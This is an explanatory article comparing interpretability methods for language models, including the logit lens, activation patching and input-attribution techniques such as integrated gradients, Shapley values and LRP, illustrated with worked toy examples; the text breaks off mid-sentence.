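# Tools for analysing language-model predictions: input attribution, the logit lens and neuron-level text analysis compared

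## What happens in a language model between the prompt and the next word?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These entries, called tokens, are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Someone who types a prompt sees only the token that comes out. Even a small model performs millions of multiplications to produce it, and the output doesn't show why the model produced that token rather than another.

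Researchers have long had three kinds of tool for explaining why a language model predicts a particular next word. Input attribution scores each prompt token by its contribution to the prediction. The logit lens and related methods translate the model's internal vectors into vocabulary tokens. Neuron-level text analysis collects passages that strongly activate a single neuron. All three depend on the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In particular, they depend on its decoder-only form, in which each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

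The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is enough to illustrate this structure. The sensible next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this pattern to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers.

### From tokens to a final vector

The prompt has 14 tokens, counting the comma. For each token, the model looks up a vector called an embedding, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. It then adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The result is a running vector for each position, called the residual stream. Each layer changes it twice, first through an attention block and then through a feed-forward block. Each block takes a rescaled copy of the stream, computes a new vector from it and adds that vector back. Researchers usually say that a block "reads" from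 the stream, meaning a matrix multiplication, and "writes" to it, meaning an addition.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer. At the last position, "to", a head compares the vector there with the vector at every position so far and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. It then passes each position's vector through a fixed matrix, averages the results with those weights, and adds the average to the stream at "to". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one part of a head determines which positions it draws from and a separate part determines what it carries over. Wang and colleagues found heads in the late layers that put an average weight of 0.59 on the position of the correct name and copy that name to the end of the sentence.

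The feed-forward block processes each position separately and consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. A neuron multiplies the stream by its input weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation, which neuron-level text analysis records. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream.

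A single neuron is a more promising thing to interpret than a single coordinate of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, so a coordinate need not mean anything on its own. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) consider neurons more likely to have meanings of their own, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. A neuron may still not have its own meaning, because many neurons share the stream's dimensions. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues count 100 times as many neurons in the layers below as there are dimensions to carry their output.

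After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised vector and a token's column is that token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

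### The final vector as a sum

Because every block only adds to the stream, the vector at the end is the embedding plus everything that the blocks have added at that position:

$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h + \sum_{\text{layers}} f_l$$

Here *e* is the embedding, $a_h$ the output of one attention head and $f_l$ the output of one feed-forward block. For GPT-2 small, the sum has 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms, ignoring constant offsets. Each feed-forward term splits further into one term per neuron. Multiplication by W_U distributes over addition, so each logit is also a sum of 157 contributions.

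To illustrate the arithmetic with made-up numbers, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the columns of W_U are (1, 0.5) for "Mary", (0, 1) for "John" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the".

| Term | Vector added | Share of "Mary" logit | Share of "John" logit | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Attention head | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
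| Feed-forward block | (0.5, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The logit of "the" comes to 2.5, and softmax turns the three logits into probabilities of 74 per cent for "Mary", 10 per cent for "John" and 16 per cent for "the".

Much of the later toolkit follows from this arithmetic. A partial sum has the same dimensions as the final one, so a researcher can multiply it by W_U partway through the model and see which tokens score highest. This method is called the logit lens. Multiplying a single row of the table by W_U gives that component's direct share of a logit. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still identifies this additive property as the reason a prediction can be broken down by component.

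The final normalisation divides the vector by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the shares add up exactly only if we hold that number at its value for this prompt. With the number fixed, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, the normalisation reduces to a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset, and we can fold its weights into the matrix that follows. A more serious problem is that the terms depend on one another, since a head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 8. A head in layer 3 may contribute almost nothing directly to the logit of "Mary" and still be indispensable because a later head uses its output.

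Some recent models also no longer simply add up their components' outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model family, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel streams, which a learned matrix mixes at every step. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) discusses this alongside another variant, Attention Residuals, in which a block receives a weighted average of the stored earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the text. These designs multiply a component's output by weights that differ from step to step, or from prompt to prompt, before it reaches the end. One can freeze those weights, as one freezes the normalisation, but that is a further approximation, and there is little experience with it. In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues released what they call the first open-source language model of the DeepSeek type and described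 the internal mechanisms of such models as unexplored.

### Forward pass, backward pass, gradient

The steps described so far make up a forward pass, one run from prompt to probabilities. A backward pass starts from one chosen number in the output and works back through every operation, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate a gradient for each internal value and each number in the embeddings. The gradient is the rate at which the chosen number would change if that value changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass gives all the gradients for one chosen number, so methods built on them need little computation.

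The gradient reliably predicts only the effect of tiny changes. For example, the function x² has a gradient of 6 at x = 3. For a step of 0.1, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.6, and the true rise is 0.61. For a step down to zero, it predicts a fall of 18, but the true fall is 9. Deleting a word from a prompt is more like the large step.

### Choosing the number to explain

A backward pass must start from a single number, and every experiment on a model must measure one. For the example prompt, that number could be the probability of "Mary", the logit of "Mary", or the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

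Changes in probability give a distorted measure of a component's effect, even though probability is the model's final output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. For example, the same addition raises a token at 0.2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent and a token at 15 per cent to about 57 per cent.

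The components' contributions to a logit add up, but the logit's absolute value is arbitrary, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A component that raises the logits of all names equally would therefore count as supporting "Mary", as the feed-forward block does in the miniature. Its contributions to the two names cancel in the logit difference.

The choice also matters because the logit difference addresses why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names in GPT-2 small, which preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49 per cent, so much of the remainder must have gone to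 words that are neither name.

Where measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it also rises when only the wrong answer's logit falls. If an experiment starts from a run in which the model favours the wrong name, almost any damage to the model will look like an improvement, so they advise checking the two logits separately. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends probabilities instead for comparing models whose logits run on different scales, and for seeing how a token ranks against the whole vocabulary. The choice of measure can change the finding. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in experiments on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the last token of the subject looked considerably more important under probability than under logit difference.

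### Readings and tests

Suppose a researcher finds that a vector in layer 8 looks like "Mary" whenever the answer is "Mary". This finding is correlational, because the researcher observed the model without changing anything. The vector may carry the answer forward, or it may be a by-product that no later layer uses. A causal test changes the vector and measures the effect on the output.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual to set out which claims each kind of evidence supports. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If its activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can claim only that refusal is decodable there, because an earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If replacing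 the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can claim that this intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Counterfactual claims, the top rung, concern what would have happened on one particular prompt under a change that nobody made. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often present associational evidence as if it supported interventional or counterfactual claims.

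The standard causal test inside a model is activation patching. Researchers first run the model on a counterfactual prompt, which is minimally changed to have a different right answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and save the output of one head. They then run the original prompt and replace that head's output with the saved one. If the logit difference shrinks sharply, the head carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching does not detect components that do the same thing on both prompts, such as one that raises the logits of all names.

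The direction of the swap also matters. Overwriting part of the original run shows whether that part was necessary, while copying it into the counterfactual run shows whether it was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that needs two inputs at once. Overwriting either input breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so an experimenter who only restored inputs one at a time would miss both.

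Lens readings are still useful because they are quick and help researchers choose what to test. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer in which the user can read any cell of the residual stream through a lens and then edit the same cell to test the reading.

A test should establish that an explanation is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and contrast it with a plausible one, which merely convinces people. In practice, this means the explanation must match what the model computes, which can be tested by changing the model or its input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Asking people whether an explanation looks right can't establish faithfulness, because they don't know how the model works.

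An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlights would show them when to trust the model, but every explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong for some input, and every method would fail a yes-or-no standard.

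### Four questions

People who ask why a model produced a word may want to know any of four things, and a different kind of tool addresses each.

| Question | Kind of tool |
|---|---|
| Which words of the prompt mattered? | Input attribution, by gradients or by deleting words |
| Which tokens does an internal vector favour? | Vocabulary projection, including the logit lens |
| What text makes a neuron respond? | Collections of the passages that activate it most |
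| Which parts of the computation mattered for this prediction? | Activation patching, and the search for circuits, the subsets of components and connections that suffice for a behaviour |

Good software for studying prompt words, internal vectors and neurons came well before good software for studying the computation. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) listed six packages (LM-Debugger, VISIT, Ecco, LIT, Inseq and Captum) that together covered the first three, but none of them could extract the relevant part of a model's computation. Researchers already had patching, but it needed hand-made pairs of prompts and a separate forward pass for every value replaced. In a model that is tiny by current standards, testing each of the 144 heads at each of the 14 positions in the sentence about Mary and John takes 2,016 passes.

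## How do input-attribution methods score the words of a prompt?

Input-attribution methods give each prompt token a score for its contribution to one number in the model's output, usually the logit of the token the model produced. The sentence about Mary and John gets 14 scores. Some methods calculate how the output responds to small changes in the token embeddings, and others run the model again with words removed. Their scores can differ widely even when all are computed correctly, because there are several reasonable ways to define a word's contribution to a prediction.

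Two toy functions show the differences. Each has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which stand for two words, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The either-word function, min(1, x₁ + x₂), equals 1 if at least one word is present. A film review containing both "superb" and "wonderful" works roughly like this, since either word would be enough to make it positive. The both-words function, x₁·x₂, equals 1 only if both words are present, just as "not bad" is praise only with both words. Each function gives 1 for the full input (1, 1) and 0 for the empty input (0, 0), so there is a total of 1 to divide between two words with identical roles.

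### Gradients at the prompt itself

The cheapest methods need one forward pass and one backward pass. If *f* is the number to explain and $e_i$ is the embedding of token *i*, the backward pass gives a gradient vector $\nabla_{e_i} f$ with as many entries as the embedding. Gradient saliency takes the length of this vector, and input times gradient takes its dot product with the embedding:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} f \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{input} \times \text{gradient}_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f$$

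Gradient saliency scores a token by the length of its gradient, which is never negative, so the score shows how sensitive the output is to the token but not whether the token raises or lowers it. The dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding can be positive or negative, so it can indicate direction too. It comes from linear models, in which a coefficient times the value of its input is exactly what that input adds to the output.

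The two formulas can score the same token quite differently. Suppose a token has embedding (1, −2) and gradient (0.5, 0.3). The dot product is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which suggests that the token counts slightly against the prediction. The gradient's length, measured as the sum of absolute values, is 0.8, which might be the highest in the prompt.

For the either-word function at (1, 1), the inputs sum to 2, which is above the cap of 1. A tiny change to either input has no effect on the output, so both gradients are 0 and both words score 0. Researchers call this saturation. For the both-words function, the gradient for each input is the value of the other, so each word scores 1 and the scores sum to 2, although the function's output is only 1.

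Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treated saturation as a basic defect. Their example is a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the function's only input gets a score of 0. They proposed a requirement called sensitivity, under which a feature must get a nonzero score if two inputs differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

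### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed is to add up gradients along a path instead of taking them only at the prompt. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input x′, which represents the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The score of each coordinate is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

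where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In other words, the method averages the gradient over the path and multiplies it by the distance the coordinate has moved. A token's score is the sum over the coordinates of its embedding.

For both toy functions, the path starts at the baseline (0, 0) and runs through the points (α, α). The either-word function has gradients of 1 until the sum reaches its cap at α = 0.5, and 0 after that, so the average for each word is 0.5. The both-words function has gradients of α, which rise steadily from 0 to 1, so the average is again 0.5.

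The scores now add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, because software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. With only four points, at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the both-words function gets scores of 0.625 each, for a total of 1.25 instead of 1, so four points are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues say the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. In *Inseq*, a paper on a software library for attributing generated text, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) chose enough points to keep the discrepancy below 0.05.

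The scores depend heavily on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) move the baseline for x₁·x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The scores change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1, because the first word is now present from the start and only the second makes a difference. Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure changes from different starting points.

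A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros. The points between the baseline and the input are also odd, since half the embedding of "Mary" isn't the embedding of any word. Ferrando and colleagues mention later variants that adapt the path to discrete text.

The path also doesn't have to be straight. If we switch on x₁ before x₂, x₁ gets all the credit in the either-word function and x₂ gets all the credit in the both-words function. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by arguing that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

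### Leaving words out

Occlusion removes one token at a time and measures the change:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without token } i)$$

For 14 tokens, occlusion takes 15 forward passes, one with the full prompt and one for each removal. It needs no gradients, so it also works when a researcher can see a model's output probabilities but not its internals. In the either-word function, removing one word leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough, so both words score 0. In the both-words function, removing either word lowers the output to 0, so both score 1. Input times gradient happens to give the same scores here, although occlusion makes a large change to the input and the gradient describes the effect of a tiny one.

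"Without" can mean several things for a language model. A researcher can delete the token, which moves every later token forward by one position, or keep the position and replace the embedding with zeros or the token with a neutral symbol. All of these produce text unlike what the model met in training. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the gap by averaging over everything that could have filled it. Their score for prompt token *i* is

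$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with token } i \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator is a weighted average of the response's probability with each token in the vocabulary at position *i*. Each weight is the probability of that token given the rest of the prompt, both before and after position *i*. A language model predicts each token only from those before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive the weights from its next-token probabilities. If the response has a probability of 0.5 with the real token and the weighted average is 0.05, the token scores log 10, or about 2.3. The average has one term for each vocabulary entry, so calculating it takes far more computation than a single deletion.

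One-at-a-time removal misses words that can stand in for each other. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a coalition among its members, deals with this by removing words in every combination. Let N be the set of all *n* tokens, S a subset of them without token *i*, and v(S) the model's output when only the tokens in S are present. The score is

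$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction averages over all the orders in which the words could be added to an empty prompt. The Shapley value of word *i* is the average change in the output when that word is added. In the either-word function, only the first word added raises the output to 1, and in the both-words function only the second does. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so all four scores are 0.5.

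An exact calculation requires the output for every subset of tokens, which takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 forward passes for the sentence about Mary and John and more than 10³⁰ for a prompt of 100 tokens. Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible above about 20 features. Researchers therefore sample, either drawing some of the orders at random or fitting a regression to some of the subsets.

The regression approach also underlies LIME, an older method. It runs the model on many versions of the prompt with random words missing and fits a linear formula to the outputs:

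$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the version contains token *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and the fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ are the scores. LIME gives more weight to versions that resemble the original prompt. KernelSHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, fits the same formula with different weights, chosen so that fitting it to every possible subset would give the exact Shapley values. These weights are highest for versions with almost all or almost none of the tokens. For a prompt of 14 tokens, a version that lacks one token gets 924 times the weight of a version that lacks seven.

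LIME's scores depend on how quickly its weights shrink as more words are removed. If all four combinations of the toy inputs have equal weight, each word in each function gets 0.5. If nearly all the weight goes to versions with at most one word missing, the scores approach those of occlusion, which are 0 for each word in the either-word function and 1 for each word in the both-words function.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for the two toy functions but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. On the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

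### Equal scores, opposite logic

| Method | Passes for a 14-token prompt | Either word suffices | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 15 forward | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
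| Shapley values (exact) | 16,384 forward | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The two methods that satisfy completeness give the functions the same scores. Someone who reads "superb 0.5, wonderful 0.5" can't tell whether the verdict would stay the same if one word were removed. The methods that need less computation give the functions different scores, but these are misleading in another way. Scores of 0 and 0 suggest that neither word matters, although the output drops to 0 when both are removed, and scores of 1 and 1 add up to twice the output.

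No rule for dividing the total can avoid this, because the difference lies in how the words combine, which scores for single words cannot show. The joint effect of the pair is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0). For the either-word function it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which marks the words as substitutes. For the both-words function it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, which marks them as complements. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension of Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index, which scores groups of features in this way. But a prompt of 14 tokens has 91 pairs, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has almost half a million, so users seldom see joint effects. A large gap between a word's occlusion score and its integrated-gradients score is a warning sign that takes less computation to find.

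### Attention weights

Each attention head assigns weights to the positions in the prompt, and these weights look like word scores. Averaging the last position's weights over heads and layers gives one score per token and requires only the forward pass.

These weights measure how much a head draws from a position, not how much that position affects the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues point out that they leave out the size of the vectors a head combines. A position with weight 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08 to the average, while one with weight 0.2 and a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. The weights are also the same whichever output token we want to explain. A head that draws heavily from the position of "Mary" may raise the logit of "Mary", lower it, or do neither.

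Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers. By layer 9, the vector at the position of "Mary" contains information that earlier heads moved there from other words. Attention rollout accounts for this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, so that a token's score includes every route from its position to the last position. It still ignores the feed-forward blocks.

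### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes backwards through the network like a backward pass, but it divides up the output instead of calculating gradients. As *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) explains, researchers first designed it to find the pixels behind the predictions of image classifiers. The whole output counts as "relevance" at the top. Each layer then passes its relevance down to the layer below in proportion to what each input contributed:

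$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$$

Here $x_i$ is an input to the layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to output *j*, and $R_j$ is the relevance that output *j* has received from the layer above. A small constant is added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 at the input (1, 1) and has a relevance of 6. The first input contributed two thirds of the 3, so it gets two thirds of the relevance, which is 4, and the second gets 2. The total is still 6. Because each layer conserves relevance in this way, the scores of the prompt tokens add up to the output, minus any share assigned to constant offsets.

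Non-linear steps need their own rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rule for a neuron's activation function, which passes the relevance through unchanged. It also notes that early versions of LRP for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks.

Attention is harder to handle because a head multiplies attention weights by vectors, and both depend on the prompt. The both-words function is a simple example of such a multiplication. Input times gradient gives each factor the full value of the product, so the total would double at every multiplication. A rule that conserves relevance has to divide the value between the factors, for instance by giving half to each.

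Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to attention layers. According to *AttnLRP*, the method scores internal vectors as well as prompt tokens, and takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. That makes it an attractive compromise for large models, where 300 passes per prediction may be too many. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses this style of LRP as the input times a modified gradient. To compute that gradient, the software changes the local rules at non-linear functions, attention and normalisation, and leaves the rest of the backward pass as it is.

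LRP's scores depend on how a network computes its output as well as on what the output is. Suppose two networks each compute the product of three inputs, all equal to 1, and LRP gives each factor half the score of every multiplication. A network that multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then the result by x₃ produces scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A network that multiplies x₂ by x₃ first produces 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, although the two networks agree on every input. Integrated gradients gives each input one third in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues reject LRP because they hold that two networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions. Their objection is strongest for someone who wants to know how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Someone who wants to know how the model computes those outputs may accept some dependence on its construction, although the halving rule does not guarantee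 that this dependence is informative.

### Scores for generated text

Most of these methods come from classification, where a model gives a single answer and each input gets a single score. A language model makes a new prediction for every token it generates. Sarti and colleagues describe the resulting scores as a matrix, with one row for each generated token. Each generated token becomes an input to the next prediction and gets a score too, so each row is one entry longer than the row before it.

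Their example is a Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job". The translation model wrote "De leraar verliest zijn baan", in which "zijn" means "his". These are some of the input-times-gradient scores for the word "zijn":

| Input token | Where it comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| her | English sentence | 0.21 |
| verliest ("loses") | Dutch output so far | 0.18 |
| leraar ("male teacher") | Dutch output so far | 0.13 |
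| job | English sentence | 0.10 |
| teacher | English sentence | 0.03 |

The English word "teacher" has almost no weight, while "leraar", the masculine noun the model had already written, has a good deal. This suggests that the error began with "leraar", which then led the model to write "zijn". Scores for the English words alone would not have revealed this possibility. One could test this hypothesis by forcing the model to write a gender-neutral noun and checking the pronoun.

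Gradient methods need more computation for longer outputs, because each backward pass starts from one number, such as the probability of a single output token. An answer of 200 tokens needs 200 backward passes for input times gradient and 10,000 for integrated gradients with 50 steps. Occlusion scales better with answer length, because if the researcher keeps the answer fixed, a single forward pass with one prompt word missing gives the new probability of every token in the answer.

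The software has to pool the numbers twice before anyone can read the matrix. Gradient methods produce one number for each coordinate of a token's embedding, 768 per token in GPT-2 small, and the software first reduces these to one number by taking their sum or the length of the vector they form. It then combines token scores into word scores, because many words consist of several tokens. Sarti and colleagues mention "Explanation", which a model may split into "Expl" and "anation". If the pieces score 0.3 and −0.2, the word scores 0.1 under addition, 0.05 under averaging and 0.3 if the software keeps the score with the largest absolute value. Papers that report word scores without the pooling rule are therefore hard to compare.

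### Why this token and not another?

A next-token prediction determines several things at once, including the next word's part of speech, grammatical form and meaning, and an ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all of them. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Input times gradient usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That is reasonable because a verb ending in "-ing" should follow "from" here, but "crying" and "walking" would fit the grammar just as well.

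Yin and Neubig therefore explain the prediction relative to an alternative, which they call the foil. For gradient methods, the change is to start the backward pass from the difference between the two outputs:

$$\text{score}_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i}\big(f_{\text{barking}} - f_{\text{crying}}\big)$$

If the outputs are logits, this is the logit difference used earlier for "Mary" and "John". For occlusion, a word's score is the drop in the output for "barking" minus the drop in the output for "crying" when that word is missing.

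"Dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", since dogs are more likely to bark than to cry, and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking", since people more often want to stop barking than walking. This happens because each word's score for the foil is subtracted from its score for "barking". In a made-up example, "from" scores 2.0 for "barking" and 1.9 for "crying", while "dog" scores 0.8 and 0.1. The contrastive scores are then 0.1 for "from" and 0.7 for "dog", so "dog" now ranks higher. Gradient saliency scores can't be subtracted this way, because the length of the difference between two vectors isn't the difference between their lengths. The software must subtract the vectors before it takes the length.

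Contrastive scoring takes hardly more computation than ordinary scoring, and it forces users to state what they want explained. They also have to choose a foil, and a poor choice produces unhelpful scores. If the foil is "the", for example, the scores will again mostly reflect grammar. On sentences where a grammatical rule determines which earlier word should matter, contrastive scores generally ranked that word somewhat higher than ordinary scores did.

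### Beyond first-order gradients

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new method for models that generate text. It addresses an old problem with gradients, which can be zero even where a larger change to the input would matter. The method adds information about curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. For example, the gradient of x² is 0 at x = 0, which suggests that x is irrelevant, but the second derivative is 2, which correctly predicts that a step of 1 raises the function by ½ × 2 × 1² = 1.

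For a prompt, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, with one entry for each pair of embedding coordinates. The 14 tokens of the Mary sentence have 10,752 coordinates in GPT-2 small, so the full matrix would have about 116 million entries. HETA avoids building it by multiplying it with random vectors, which the software can do with extra backward passes. The final score for token *i* is

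$$\text{HETA}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$S_i$ is the estimated curvature for the token's embedding. $I_i$ uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much masking the token changes the whole distribution over next tokens. If masking changes the probabilities of two candidates from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. $M_i$ combines attention rollout with the size of the vectors that the heads pass on, and it reduces the scores of tokens with little attention-based connection to the last position. Pramanik and colleagues set β and γ to 0.5 each, although curvature and divergence have different units. No part of the score can be negative, so it cannot show whether a token counted for or against the prediction.

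Curvature is of limited help with saturation because it is as local as the gradient. Pramanik and colleagues use the function log(1 + eˣ) to show how gradients fail. At x = −5 its gradient is 0.0067, although a move to x = 2 would raise the function from about 0.007 to 2.13. Its second derivative at x = −5 is 0.0066, which is no better an indication of that increase. The either-word function is flat around (1, 1), so both of HETA's terms would fail to detect the saturation, since the curvature there is 0 and masking one word doesn't change the output.

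In the both-words function, all the curvature is in the Hessian entry that pairs x₁ with x₂, but HETA's formula uses only the blocks that pair a token with itself. The curvature term is therefore 0 for both words, and only the masking term contributes to their scores. Pramanik and colleagues present the Hessian as a way to capture interactions between tokens, but their formula omits the entries that describe those interactions.

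Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA outperforms nine other methods on every model and dataset they tried. One of their measures is the share of the scores that falls on the relevant part of a text minus the share that falls on an irrelevant part. If the scores are non-negative and add up to 1, the result cannot exceed 1, yet they report 4.80 for HETA on the model GPT-J. The claimed advantage is hard to assess until someone explains that figure or repeats the comparison independently. They acknowledge that HETA takes longer to run and uses more memory, and for a model with 70 billion parameters they calculated the curvature only in the last six layers.

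## How far can input-attribution scores be trusted?

Nobody knows the true contribution of each word to a language model's prediction, so researchers test the faithfulness of attribution scores by changing the prompt. If "Mary" has the highest score in the prompt, removing it should change the prediction more than removing "the".

### Removing and restoring words

A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the probability of the original answer after each step. Suppose a four-token prompt gives the answer a probability of 0.9. Removing tokens in method A's order lowers it to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while method B's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Including the starting 0.9, the values average 0.32 for A and 0.54 for B. The lower average is better because it means that the important tokens were removed sooner. This average is roughly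 the area under the deletion curve. An insertion test starts from an empty prompt and restores the tokens in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise early.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are similar measures for a fixed set of top-scoring tokens. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability falls when those tokens are removed, and sufficiency is how well those tokens alone preserve the prediction.

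The results depend on how the model combines words as well as on the scores, so a poor result does not always mean that the scores are bad. In the either-word function from the previous section, removing the top word changes nothing, so every ranking fails on comprehensiveness and does perfectly on sufficiency. In the both-words function, every ranking does the reverse. The results are therefore mainly useful for comparing methods on the same model and the same prompts.

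### The problem of damaged text

If removing words from a prompt lowers the answer's probability, those words may have carried the evidence, or the model may handle incomplete text badly because it is unlike the training data. Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed two metrics to address this problem, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, which Huang and Chan (2026) examine in *Grad-ELLM*.

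Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, after scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1. A token with a score of 0.8 survives in 80 per cent of the samples, and its embedding becomes all zeros in the rest. Soft-NC does the opposite, so the same token disappears in 80 per cent of the samples. Both metrics compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no token in common:

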